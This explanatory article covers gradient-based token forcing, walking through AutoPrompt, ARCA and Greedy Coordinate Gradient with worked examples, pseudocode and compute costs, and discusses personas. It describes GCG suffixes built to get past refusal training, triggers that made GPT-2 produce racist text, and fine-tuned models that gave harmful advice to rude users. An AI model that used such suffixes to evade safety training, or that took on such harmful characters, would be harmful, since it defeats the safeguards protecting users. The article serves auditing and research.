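# Gradient-based token search for forcing language models to produce chosen outputs, and what it shows about their personas

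## What does it mean to force a language model to produce a chosen string, and why try?

Token forcing is the search for input text that makes a language model very likely to produce an output chosen in advance. The output may be one word, a sentence or just the opening of a reply. The search usually finds a short run of word fragments, often unreadable, which the researcher adds to an ordinary prompt. Since 2020 researchers have built several algorithms for this, including AutoPrompt, ARCA and Greedy Coordinate Gradient. All of them use the model's gradients, the same kind of derivatives used to train it, to decide which fragments to try. Researchers have used them to find out what a model knows, to look for failures before release and to attack its safety training. If a search makes a model open its reply as a different character would, that also raises the question of whether the search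 has found that character.

In one harmless example, the model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers Apple when asked who develops macOS, even when the user supplies a passage that credits the BBC. In *Shaping the Document, Not the Model*, Dinh Ho, Islam and colleagues (2026) searched for and found 20 tokens that made the model answer BBC when added to the end of that passage.

### Tokens and their probabilities

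A token is a word or part of a word from the model's fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, a language model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), a model given the phrase "So long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33 and "your" 0.15. To generate text, a program picks one token, appends it to the input and runs the model again on the longer input. After "all" is appended, the model gives "the" a probability of 0.77.

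The probability of a whole string is the product of these steps. The chance that the model continues with "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. For a string of three tokens t₁, t₂, t₃ after an input x, the rule reads:

p(t₁ t₂ t₃ | x) = p(t₁ | x) × p(t₂ | x, t₁) × p(t₃ | x, t₁, t₂)

The program can draw each token at random from the distribution, which is called sampling, or always take the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. With greedy decoding, the same input always gives the same output.

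### What a chat model receives

A language model receives a chat as a single sequence of tokens. A chat template, the formatting rule that comes with each chat model, builds that sequence by placing markers around the messages. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* shows that Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B use different markers even though both descend from the same base model. In many templates, the sequence ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying.

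Chat formatting markers strongly affect how a model responds to a request. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, without chat formatting, a request for a poem about cats. Instead of writing a poem, the model continued the text with the metadata of a programming notebook, as if the request were one field in such a file.

In a token-forcing search on a chat model, the suffix (the short run of tokens that the search can change) normally sits in the user's turn. The target string, the exact text whose probability the search tries to raise, comes directly after the marker that opens the reply. Anyone who controls the whole sequence can also write the first tokens of the reply and let the model continue from there, which is called prefilling. Hugging Face's guide recommends it for harmless purposes such as getting an answer in a fixed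 data format. Prefilling inserts the words directly, however improbable they are under the model, whereas a suffix has to make the model produce them.

### The token-forcing loss

A search needs a number to improve. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, the paper that introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient, used the negative logarithm of the target's probability:

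loss = −ln p(target | prompt, suffix)

The loss is zero when the model is certain to produce the target, and it grows without limit as the target's probability falls toward zero. The search changes only the suffix, not the model's weights.

Suppose a user asks for the capital of France, and a researcher wants the reply to begin "Once upon a". Suppose also that the tokenizer splits this target into three tokens, and that some suffix gives them the following probabilities.

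| Token | Probability, given everything before it | Negative logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| upon | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| a | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| Whole string | 0.36 | 1.02 |

Multiplying the token probabilities gives the string a probability of 0.36, and adding their negative logarithms gives a loss of about 1.02. Some researchers, including Dinh Ho and colleagues, divide the loss by the number of tokens, which would give the same target a loss of 0.34.

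The 0.8 for "upon" is its probability after "Once", however unlikely the model was to write "Once" itself. For many targets, the first token therefore adds the most to the loss. If the model had given "Once" one chance in a thousand before the search, with the other two probabilities unchanged, the loss would have been 7.24, with 6.91 of it from "Once" alone. The search would then have lowered the loss only by making "Once" more likely as the first word of the reply.

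A low loss also doesn't guarantee that the string appears. With the probabilities in the table, sampling would produce "Once upon a" in 36 replies out of 100. Greedy decoding would produce it every time, barring a tie at the first token, because each of its tokens has a probability of at least 0.5 and no rival can beat that. For the same reason, Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* that a string with a total probability of at least 0.5 is guaranteed to be the greedy output. They found that much smaller values often suffice. But if a target's first token has a probability of 0.4 and a rival has 0.45, greedy decoding will never produce the target. If the target's other tokens are practically certain, its loss is still only 0.92, lower than the 1.02 above.

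### Personas

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining. All sorts of people wrote that text, and much of it contains fictional characters. The model can predict the next token better if it can work out what kind of speaker produced the text so far. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) defines a persona as the underlying traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone can write formally at work and casually to friends and still be one persona, because the way they respond to each situation stays constant. In a language model, a persona is a character that the model enacts, and the evidence for it is a consistent pattern of traits, values and self-description.

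Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argued that dialogue with a language model is best understood as role play, and that the model does not settle on one role at the start. They compared it to twenty questions. A person who plays fairly picks an object and sticks to it, but a model can answer consistently without having picked one. If the user regenerates the final reveal, the model may name a different object that fits the earlier answers equally well. Shanahan and colleagues suggest that a conversation similarly leaves open a distribution of characters consistent with the text so far, and that each new turn narrows or shifts this distribution.

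Marks and colleagues described the persona selection model in 2026. In this view, pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters, and post-training (the later stages that turn it into a chat assistant) draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant, as the default. They distinguish the model from the Assistant as one would distinguish an author from a character in the author's story. Part of their evidence comes from fine-tuning experiments in which a model trained to write insecure code went on to express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. Insecure code and hostility have no obvious technical link, but a malicious character might well produce both.

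Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the account is, and newer evidence complicates it. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about human characters. In 100 of the stories, a helpful character receives an insult and starts giving subtly harmful advice. The fine-tuned assistant then gave harmful advice in 16% of test conversations in which the user turned rude, against 0.9% for a model trained only on the benign stories. The default character had picked up traits from characters that nobody had labelled as the assistant, and the researchers think this may conflict with the persona selection model because the stories contained no AI.

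The same experiment shows that a model's good behavior under ordinary prompts tells us little about which other characters different prompts could bring out. The fine-tuned model never gave harmful advice to polite users, so a tester who was always polite would have found nothing wrong. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) concludes that post-training ties models to their default character only loosely. Shanahan and colleagues had already warned against the opposite mistake of treating whatever a hostile prompt brings out as the model's real self. A jailbreak (a prompt that gets past safety training) shows that the model can play a disagreeable character, but on their account the model has no authentic voice for a jailbreak to expose.

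### Why search by gradient, and what it takes

People do look for other characters by writing prompts by hand, but this finds only what someone thought to try. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) built the search in *AUTOPROMPT* to remove this guesswork from tests of what models know. When telling favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, the model RoBERTa scored 85.2% with a sensible hand-written prompt and 91.4% with an automatically found one. The gap was wider for the smaller model BERT, which scored 63.2% with the hand-written prompt and 82.3% with the automatic one. No one would have arrived at the winning prompts by intuition. Jones and colleagues make the same case for auditing, arguing that some important failures are rare and that the inputs that trigger them can be too odd for a person to come up with.

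Wording also matters a surprising amount. Dinh Ho and colleagues wrote ten different instructions telling a model to go along with a passage that contradicted what it knew. On Llama, the worst instruction worked on 55% of passages and the best on 96%, while optimized suffixes, each fitted to its own passage, worked on all of them. The ranking of the instructions changed from one model to the next. On Gemma-2-9B, the best hand-written instruction narrowly outperformed the suffixes, 99.4% to 97.8%, but the researchers picked that instruction after seeing all ten scores.

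Gradient-based search needs white-box access, a term that Casper and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, use for access to a system's inner workings, such as its weights, activations and gradients. With black-box access, an auditor can only send queries and read the outputs. In practice, the search therefore requires either a model whose weights are public or a developer willing to grant access. Using the resulting suffix doesn't require white-box access, because the suffix is text that anyone can paste into a prompt. Zou and colleagues found that suffixes optimized on open models sometimes worked on commercial models whose weights they could not access.

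### A few words against a pattern of conduct

The token-forcing loss scores only a few words in one place, while a persona is a pattern of behavior. A model that opens a reply with "Once upon a" satisfies the loss, but it may then name Paris in its usual helpful manner. To show that the suffix brought out a storyteller, the model would have to keep answering as one when the user asks about a tax form or asks who is speaking. A sustained persona holds across unrelated questions and later turns, beyond the forced words.

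The gap between the two can be large even when the target is a simple factual claim. Dinh Ho and colleagues tested whether a model forced to attribute macOS to the BBC would also give matching answers to related questions, such as which country the developer is based in. On Llama and Mistral-7B, the searches reduced the average loss to 0.002, or a probability of about 99.8% per token. Yet Llama gave the matching answer to only 16% of the follow-up questions and Mistral to 41%. Gemma did so for 77%, so the gap depends heavily on the model.

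They also repeated the original question in the next turn, with the passage and suffix still in the conversation. Llama kept to the forced answer in 17% of cases and often corrected itself unprompted. When a plain instruction had produced the first answer, Llama kept to it in 81% of cases, so two prompts that work equally well on the first reply can differ widely on the second. Mistral again behaved differently, keeping to the answer slightly more often with the suffix than with the instruction. Adding the repeated question to the loss made the suffixes more durable. On 48 Llama items that had failed the repeat, suffixes optimized for both turns succeeded in 96% of cases, compared with 15% when the same amount of extra search went into the first turn alone. These results come from single runs on small models, and they concern a belief about macOS rather than a personality. Still, the suffixes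 mostly changed what the loss measured, and a loss on an opening phrase captures very little of a character.

A successful search may have found a prompt that moves the model to a different character, but this is also open to dispute. Marks and colleagues doubt it for the unreadable strings that gradient searches tend to produce, because nothing in such a string suggests that the Assistant would behave differently on reading it. They think the string exploits something like a software bug, so that the model is still enacting the Assistant but doing it badly. A change of character should show up in the model's answers to questions that weren't used in the search, whereas there is no particular reason to expect a bug to produce the same traits twice.

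## How can a gradient help choose a discrete token?

A language model first replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers from a table with one row for every token in the vocabulary. From there on the model only does arithmetic, so a program can compute the gradient of the token-forcing loss with respect to any embedding in the suffix. The gradient has one entry for each number in the embedding, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that number rises. In training, gradient descent uses such gradients to repeatedly nudge the model's weights, which can take any value, in the direction that lowers the loss. But each position in the suffix can only hold one of the rows in the table, and a small step from one row almost never lands on another.

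Suppose a model's embeddings have two numbers each (a small version of BERT uses 768). One suffix token has the embedding (1, 0), the loss is 5.0 and the gradient is (2, −1), so the loss should fall if the first number goes down or the second goes up. The vocabulary has three possible replacements: A at (0, 1), B at (−1, 0) and C at (1, 1). Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 moves the embedding to (0.8, 0.1), but no token has that embedding.

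A researcher who controls the model's internals can feed it that point anyway. Researchers call a sequence of such free vectors a soft prompt. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) looked for suffixes that make a model answer in German. He used free vectors to estimate the best result any suffix could reach, since free vectors aren't limited to the vocabulary. But nobody can type a soft prompt into a chat window, and Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023) point out in *Hard Prompts Made Easy* that soft prompts don't carry over to a model with different embeddings.

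A soft prompt can be turned into text by rounding each vector to the nearest token, which *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) describes as perhaps the most straightforward method. Wen and colleagues cite evidence that this rounding badly damages a soft prompt that had worked well.

Rounding after every step instead can leave the search stuck. In the example, the nearest token to (0.8, 0.1) is the one the search started from, so the next step begins at the same place with the same gradient. This happens with any step size below one third. A step size between one third and one leads to A, and a larger one leads to B, so the outcome depends on a setting unrelated to how good the tokens are. PEZ, a method from Wen and colleagues, avoids getting stuck this way by computing the gradient at the rounded token but adding up the steps in an unrounded copy. After four steps of 0.1, the copy would be at (0.2,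 0.4), where the nearest token is A.

### Scoring every swap at once

AutoPrompt, ARCA and Greedy Coordinate Gradient don't take steps through the space between tokens. They build on an idea from Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, who used the gradient to predict what would happen to the loss if one token replaced another. Close to the current embedding, the loss changes at a nearly constant rate in any given direction, and the gradient supplies that rate. Let e(u) be the embedding of the current token u, e(v) the embedding of a possible replacement v, and g the gradient at e(u). Assuming that the rate stays constant all the way from e(u) to e(v) gives a first-order estimate:

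predicted change in loss = g · (e(v) − e(u))

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. For A, the difference between the embeddings is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), so the predicted change is 2 × (−1) + (−1) × 1 = −3. The same calculation gives −4 for B and −1 for C.

Ebrahimi and colleagues wrote their estimate in terms of one-hot vectors. A one-hot vector has an entry for every token in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the token in use and 0 everywhere else. As *ADAPT* (2026) explains, multiplying this vector by the embedding table picks out the token's row, and unlike a lookup, it has a derivative. The derivative with respect to the entry for v is g · e(v), and these values together form the one-hot gradient. In the example it is 2 for the current token, −1 for A, −2 for B and 1 for C. Subtracting the current token's 2 from the others gives the predicted changes again.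 This subtraction is the same for every candidate, so a program that only ranks them can skip it.

A suffix of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000 allow about 600,000 single-token swaps, and testing them all would take 600,000 runs of the model. Estimating the effect of every swap takes only one forward run, one backward run to get the gradient, and some multiplication.

Ebrahimi and colleagues designed HotFlip for a different purpose, to raise a model's loss, and mainly targeted a news classifier that read text letter by letter. Changing the last letter of "mood" to a P in a story about Soweto's centenary moved the classifier from 57% confidence in "World" to 95% in "Sci/Tech". By changing up to a tenth of the letters, the search made the classifier at least 90% confident in a wrong answer on more than 90% of the items.

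The predictions can still be badly wrong. Suppose running the invented model on all three swaps gives the following exact losses.

| Swap to | Predicted change | Predicted loss | Exact loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| B | −4 | 1.0 | 5.5 |
| C | −1 | 4.0 | 4.7 |

Choosing B, the top-ranked candidate, would raise the loss from 5.0 to 5.5. A is the best swap, and even C, which ranks last, does better than B. The estimate fails because the loss function is curved and B is farthest from the starting point, at 2 units away compared with about 1.4 for A and 1 for C. *GlitchMiner* (2024), a method for finding tokens that make models malfunction, restricts its search to nearby tokens for this reason. However, this restriction can exclude the best token. In the example, a search limited to a distance of 1 would find C and never consider A.

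AutoPrompt and the searches that followed it use the estimate only to draw up a shortlist. They then run the model on each shortlisted swap and keep the best. With a shortlist of two, the search in the example would test B and A and keep A. The survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes this as combining the speed of the gradient with the accuracy of a direct check. HotFlip chose its edits by the estimate alone. In the later searches, the shortlist must contain a good swap, but its order doesn't matter. In its account of Greedy Coordinate Gradient, *ADAPT* lists a link between a token's gradient and its actual effect as an assumption of the method.

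### One trigger for every input

HotFlip edited one text at a time. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for a short trigger that would push any input from a dataset toward a chosen prediction. They usually started from a filler such as "the the the", averaged the gradient over a batch of inputs, and used the swap estimate to shortlist tokens for each position. They then tested the shortlisted tokens by their actual loss on the batch. Testing more candidates per position greatly improved the results. They also tried taking gradient steps and rounding to the nearest token, but this converged more slowly.

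Adding three words to the start of favorable film reviews cut one classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. Another task is to decide whether one sentence entails a second, contradicts it or does neither. Adding the word "nobody" to the second sentence made one model label 99.43% of the entailment pairs as contradictions.

Wallace and colleagues traced this to the dataset. Of all the words in the second sentences, "nobody" had the strongest statistical association with the contradiction label. Other strongly associated words worked without any gradient search. With "no" added, the model classified only 2.26% of entailment pairs correctly. So the search had found a shortcut that the classifier learned from its training data.

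They also applied the method to GPT-2, an early text generator. Because a fluent model adapts its continuation to the user's text, they aimed for output similar to a set of targets instead of one exact string. A six-token trigger optimized toward racist text produced explicitly racist statements in 63 of 100 samples. The same trigger did so in 58 of 100 samples from a larger GPT-2 that wasn't used in the search. A trigger could therefore change the content of generated text as well as a predicted label, although these samples don't show whether the change would last through a conversation.

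### How AutoPrompt works

Shin and colleagues adapted the trigger search to test what a model had learned in pretraining. They used BERT and RoBERTa, masked language models that fill in a blank using the words on both sides of it. A template turns each task into filling in a blank. For film reviews, the template consists of the review, a few trigger tokens and a blank at the end. The trigger tokens are the same for every review, so the search can't tailor them to a particular one.

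The word in the blank then has to be converted into a positive or negative label. Many words could express approval, so Shin and colleagues gave each class a set of label tokens and added up their probabilities. To choose the sets, they trained a simple classifier on the model's internal representation of the blank and looked for vocabulary tokens that scored highly for each class. RoBERTa's label tokens included "marvelous" and the fragment "philanthrop" for good reviews, and "worse" and "incompetence" for bad ones. Using three label tokens per class instead of one raised accuracy by about 5 points on BERT and 10 on RoBERTa.

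The trigger tokens start out as blanks themselves. The search then repeats the following steps:

1. Compute the gradient at one trigger position over a batch of labeled examples.
2. Use the swap estimate to shortlist the tokens that should most increase the probability of the correct labels. For film reviews the shortlist held 10 or 100 tokens.
3. Run the model with each shortlisted token on a separate batch, and keep the token that works best.
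4. Score the resulting prompt on held-out examples. At the end, return the best-scoring prompt from the whole search.

The best film-review prompt found for RoBERTa placed the words "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" between the review and the blank. It scored 2.6 points higher than a simple classifier trained on RoBERTa's internal representations, but 5.3 points lower than a fully fine-tuned RoBERTa. The prompt found for BERT scored about a point lower than a simple classifier trained on BERT's representations.

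AutoPrompt's results on entailment depended heavily on the balance of the data. In the standard dataset, 56.7% of the sentence pairs are neutral, and AutoPrompt scored only 62.3% with BERT and 65.0% with RoBERTa. On a version with equal numbers of each label, where guessing would score 33.3%, it scored 55.4% with BERT and 69.3% with RoBERTa, compared with 84.0% for a fine-tuned BERT. Contradiction was the easiest label, and the label tokens AutoPrompt chose for it included "Nobody" and "nor". On two other datasets, which tested paraphrase and entailment, neither searched nor hand-written prompts did much better than chance.

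Shin and colleagues made their boldest claim about fact retrieval, concluding that BERT contained more factual knowledge than earlier tests had shown. The LAMA benchmark contains facts in 41 relations, such as place of birth or official language, and each relation has a hand-written prompt with a blank for the answer. The researchers collected up to 1,000 other facts per relation and searched for five or seven trigger tokens to go between the subject and the blank. They barred proper nouns and known answers from the trigger so that the search couldn't raise the score by putting common answers in the prompt. BERT's first choice was correct for 31.1% of the facts with the hand-written prompts and 34.1% with the best earlier automatic ones, which came from text mining and paraphrasing. With seven searched tokens, it was correct for 43.3%.

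### Did the model know the answer, or did the prompt supply it?

That conclusion holds only if the prompt itself supplied none of the answers. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, showed that the facts used to fit the prompts revealed a good deal about the answers. This had seemed unlikely because those facts concerned other people and places. Knowing that Dante was born in Florence, for example, doesn't help anyone work out where John Donne was born.

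They began by answering the LAMA questions without a language model. Always giving the most common training answer for each relation scored 17.3%. For the continent relation, that answer was Antarctica, which made up 72% of the cases. A Naive Bayes classifier, which counts how often each word in a name goes with each answer, scored 24.6%. It learned, for instance, that an organization with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA, and that Chevrolet makes the Chevrolet Impala. BERT scored 31.1% with hand-written prompts, which is less impressive given these baselines.

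Next they tested whether a prompt search could exploit such patterns. They ran the searches on a network with BERT's design but random weights, which contains no facts, so any correct answer has to come from the training examples. AutoPrompt got nothing right on this network. OptiPrompt, their own method, which optimizes free vectors instead of trigger tokens, got 19.9% right on a reduced version of the test. In a milder control, they randomized only BERT's embeddings. AutoPrompt answered 57.5% of the continent questions correctly, and every correct answer was Antarctica.

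AutoPrompt's score of zero on the random network doesn't rule out that its prompts exploit patterns in the training data. Zhong and colleagues think the search has more trouble making progress on that network. On the real BERT, they found six relations for which AutoPrompt's prompt produced the most common training answer more than 95% of the time. For the relation "position held", it produced "bishop" for every person in the test. The search wasn't allowed to put answers in the trigger, but it found "consecrated" instead. Shin and colleagues had themselves warned that, with unbalanced training data, their prompts often just made the majority answer more likely.

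Ordinary wording can have the same effect. Adding "a" to the end of the hand-written prompt "has the position of" raised BERT's rate of answering "bishop" from 9.5% to 50.9%. The true share was 27.3%.

To find out how much of AutoPrompt's gain remained, Zhong and colleagues split the benchmark into easy and hard facts. They classed a fact as easy if Naive Bayes could predict it, or if a BERT with random weights or random embeddings could do so after fine-tuning on the training facts. This gave 10,546 easy facts and 23,493 hard ones. The table shows the percentage of facts the real BERT answered correctly, using the published five-token prompts for AutoPrompt.

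| Prompt | All facts | Easy facts | Hard facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 31.1 | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| AutoPrompt | 42.2 | 68.2 | 26.7 |
| OptiPrompt | 48.6 | 75.6 | 33.0 |

AutoPrompt beats the hand-written prompts by nearly 27 points on the easy facts but only 2.4 on the hard ones. Part of that 2.4 comes from one poor hand-written prompt. For citizenship, BERT had to complete "is ... citizen", where an adjective such as "Danish" fits better than the country name the benchmark expects. That prompt scored zero, while AutoPrompt got 43.1% of the hard citizenship facts right. Because the scores are averages over 41 relations, this relation accounts for about one point of the lead. On the relations about capital cities, where each country has its own capital and there is no common answer to learn, the hand-written prompts did better, by 68.0% to 58.0%.

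AutoPrompt's broader claim, that hand-written prompts understate what BERT has stored, probably still holds, but its own scores greatly overstate the gap. OptiPrompt's lead of almost 9 points on the hard facts is better evidence, though Zhong and colleagues caution that some other method might predict those facts from the training data too. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2021) was more critical, attributing the decent scores in earlier fact-retrieval work mainly to biased prompts that overfitted quirks of the datasets. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) tested models on each fact in many wordings and found that they had stored more facts than the best single template retrieved.

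*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) offers stricter terms for such results. It counts a fact as encoded if the model reproduces it in any suitable context, and as known only if the model can recall it however the question is phrased and from either end of the relation. A single prompt found by search can show at most that a fact is encoded, and the controls on random networks show that it may not establish even that.

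Token forcing is more prone to this problem than AutoPrompt was. AutoPrompt used the same few trigger tokens for hundreds of subjects, so those tokens could encode little beyond the most common answers. A suffix fitted to one prompt and one target string only has to encode that string.

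## How do ARCA and Greedy Coordinate Gradient search for a prompt?

ARCA and Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), both from 2023, apply the kind of search AutoPrompt used for filling in a single blank to models that write whole strings. ARCA can change the output as well as the prompt, so it can search for any output with a certain property. GCG changes only a suffix and keeps the target string fixed.

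### Searching for a prompt and an output together

Jones and colleagues built ARCA (Autoregressive Randomized Coordinate Ascent) to audit models before release. An auditor often knows what kind of failure to look for but not the specific words it will involve. For example, any French prompt that a model continues in English would show that the model switches languages partway through a text.

The search therefore has two unknowns, a prompt x and an output o, each with a set number of tokens. The auditor supplies a score φ(x, o) that is high when the pair has the property of interest. In the language example, φ adds a measure of how French the prompt is to a measure of how English the output is. The problem is then:

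maximize φ(x, o), where o is the model's greedy output for x

Without the condition on o the task would be trivial, since anyone can write an English phrase after a French one. But the condition gives a gradient search nothing to follow. A small change in the probabilities usually leaves the greedy output as it was. Jones and colleagues replaced the condition with a reward for probability:

maximize φ(x, o) + λ ln p(o | x)

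The number λ sets how much the probability counts relative to the property. Since ln p(o | x) is the token-forcing loss with its sign reversed, ARCA does ordinary token forcing when the auditor fixes the output and scores only its probability. The program counts a pair as a success only if the model produces o under greedy decoding.

A search that can change both the prompt and the output can move the output directly toward the property. If an auditor changed only the prompt and scored whatever the model wrote, almost every prompt would score badly for a rare property, so the scores would do little to guide the search.

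In principle, the same method could look for a change of character. An auditor could search for any short output in which the speaker claims to be someone other than the assistant, instead of forcing a particular sentence such as "I am a sailor". However, Jones and colleagues say that ARCA can't yet audit for failures that no single prompt-output pair or objective can specify, and a sustained persona would be such a failure.

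### One ARCA update

ARCA changes one token at a time. Like AutoPrompt, it uses a first-order estimate to shortlist candidate tokens, but it changes the estimate in two ways.

The first concerns where to compute the gradient. AutoPrompt computes it only at the current token, while ARCA averages the gradients at 32 tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. In the earlier example with replacement tokens A, B and C, the gradient at the current token was (2, −1), which ranked B first even though B was the worst swap. Suppose the gradient at B is (−2.5, −1). Their average is (−0.25, −1), which gives scores of −1 for A, 0.25 for B and −1.25 for C. Lower scores are better, so a shortlist of two would contain C and A, and the exact test would pick A.

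A different random draw could produce a worse ranking. Jones and colleagues conjecture that averaging many gradients makes the estimate less noisy and more accurate across the whole vocabulary. Averaging adds little time, because one batched backward pass computes all 32 gradients.

The second change applies only to output tokens. Suppose the output currently reads "Once upon the" and ARCA is updating its last token. The gradient of the log-probability at that token reflects only how the token affects the output tokens after it. There are none, so the gradient is zero, and it contains no information about how likely the model is to write the token itself. But one forward run gives exactly that for every token in the vocabulary, such as 0.9 for "a" after "Once upon". For a candidate token v at position i of the output, ARCA splits the log-probability in two:

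ln p(o | x) = ln p(tokens before i, then v | x) + ln p(tokens after i | x, tokens before i, v)

The forward run supplies the first term exactly. ARCA estimates the second term, along with φ, from the averaged gradients. A full update has four steps:

1. Move to the next position in the prompt or output and hold all other tokens fixed.
2. Score every token in the vocabulary with the averaged estimate. If the position is in the output, add the exact log-probability.
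3. Compute the full objective exactly for the 32 best-scoring tokens, and keep the best one.
4. Stop if the model now produces o greedily and φ is above a chosen threshold.

ARCA passes through the positions up to 50 times. With an eight-token prompt and a fixed output, that comes to at most 50 × 8 × 32 = 12,800 exact tests. In the experiments with three-token outputs, successful searches took an average of 11.5 seconds on one GPU.

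### What ARCA found

Jones and colleagues tested ARCA on a version of GPT-2 with 762 million parameters and on GPT-J, which has 6 billion. They compared it with AutoPrompt and with GBDA, a method that uses gradient descent to adjust the probability of every token at each position, then keeps the most probable token at each one.

One task was to find prompts that the model would complete with the name of a particular US senator. The prompt couldn't contain tokens from the name, since the model might then copy them. The table shows average success rates across the 100 senators, with five runs for each.

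| Model and permitted prompts | ARCA | AutoPrompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, any tokens | 72% | 58% |
| GPT-2, lowercase only | 55% | 30% |
| GPT-J, any tokens | 58% | 50% |
| GPT-J, lowercase only | 41% | 26% |

GBDA never exceeded 5%. The output was fixed, so the correction for output tokens did not affect the ranking. ARCA's lead over AutoPrompt therefore came from averaging the gradients.

Some of the prompts exposed factual errors. GPT-2 completed "Florida governor" with Rick Scott, who had since left that office, and "Oklahoma Senator" with John Cornyn, who represents Texas.

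In another task, the targets were toxic comments of one to three tokens from a public dataset. All three methods failed on most of the three-token comments. For some comments, there may be no prompt that makes the model produce them greedily, so Jones and colleagues also calculated success rates over only the comments that at least one run of any method had reached. By that measure, on GPT-2, ARCA succeeded on 58% of the three-token comments, AutoPrompt on 29% and GBDA on 4%. These figures overstate the success of all three methods because they leave out any comment that only a better search could have reached.

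ARCA's advantage over AutoPrompt was largest when the output could vary. In a search for inoffensive prompts with offensive completions, ARCA reliably found examples on both models, while AutoPrompt found none in 200 random starts. ARCA also found some French and German prompts that GPT-2 continued in English, while AutoPrompt found none. Jones and colleagues attribute this to ARCA's correction for output tokens. AutoPrompt lacks this correction, so it shortlists output tokens regardless of whether the model would write them after the text so far.

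A search for text with a given property is limited by how well its score measures that property. Jones and colleagues avoided using a neural toxicity classifier as φ because the search found text that fooled the classifier without being toxic. Instead, they scored each token separately and added up the results. But a prompt can score well as French token by token without being a French sentence. One example was "faire affluent lieu versdu", which GPT-2 continued with "is of the poor". Many of the other "French" prompts relied on words that also exist in English, such as "chef", "tenant" and "latitude". An English continuation is therefore less surprising than it would be if the prompts were clearly French.

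Some prompts also worked on a larger model. Jones and colleagues took 100 three-token prompts that had made GPT-2 produce toxic two-token comments and gave them to a version of GPT-3. Its output began with the same token as GPT-2's in half of the cases and was toxic in a fifth.

### How Greedy Coordinate Gradient works

Zou and colleagues developed GCG for chat models that developers had trained to refuse harmful requests. Earlier automatic searches had struggled with such models. GCG leaves the user's request unchanged and adds a suffix after it, which might start out as 20 exclamation marks. Each step replaces one token of the suffix. With the settings that Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, used to make models produce chosen sentences, the algorithm is:

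```
suffix = 20 starting tokens
repeat 1,000 times:
    compute the one-hot gradient at all 20 positions
    for each position:
        shortlist the 256 tokens with the most negative gradient
    repeat 256 times:
        copy the suffix
        pick a random position in the copy
        replace its token with a random one from that position's shortlist
        run the model to get the copy's exact loss
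    suffix = the copy with the lowest exact loss
return suffix
```

The best copy replaces the current suffix even if its loss is higher, so the loss can rise from one step to the next. For a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the amount of computation is as follows.

| Quantity | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Possible swaps at each step | 20 × 32,000 | 640,000 |
| Shortlisted swaps at each step | 20 × 256 | 5,120 |
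| Swaps tested exactly at each step | | 256 |
| Exact tests in the whole search | 1,000 × 256 | 256,000 |

Testing every possible swap at every step would take 640 million runs of the model, 2,500 times as many as GCG uses. At each step, GCG tests only 256 swaps drawn at random from the 5,120 on its shortlist, so it usually misses the best one. The best swap it tests ranks about 20th on the shortlist on average. That is good enough to make progress, and the next step starts with a new gradient and new shortlists. The search tests at most 256,000 of the roughly 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token suffixes, so a failed run doesn't show that no suffix would have worked.

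Zou and colleagues used 500 steps with 512 tests each, which also makes 256,000 tests. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *TROPT*, estimate that such a run takes roughly 3 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations on current open models. On the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, a run took about 60 minutes on one GPU with their code and 149 minutes with a popular older program that runs the same algorithm. Cherepanova and Zou needed about 100 GPU-hours for 200 target sentences, or half an hour each.

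### All positions compete

Zou and colleagues describe GCG as a simple extension of AutoPrompt. AutoPrompt first chooses a position and then tests its whole shortlist there, while GCG spreads its tests over all positions and makes the best swap it finds.

Suppose the best available swap at position 3 would lower the loss by 0.1, and the best one at position 14 would lower it by 1.5. If AutoPrompt is working on position 3, it can lower the loss by at most 0.1 in that step. GCG makes about 13 of its 256 tests at each position. It may miss the best swap at position 14, but a good one there would still lower the loss more than any swap at position 3.

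| | AutoPrompt | ARCA | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can change | Trigger tokens | Prompt and, if wanted, output | Suffix |
| Where it computes the gradient | Current token | 32 random tokens, averaged | Current tokens |
| Positions tested per step | One | One | All |
| Swaps tested | Whole shortlist | Whole shortlist | Random sample of the shortlists |

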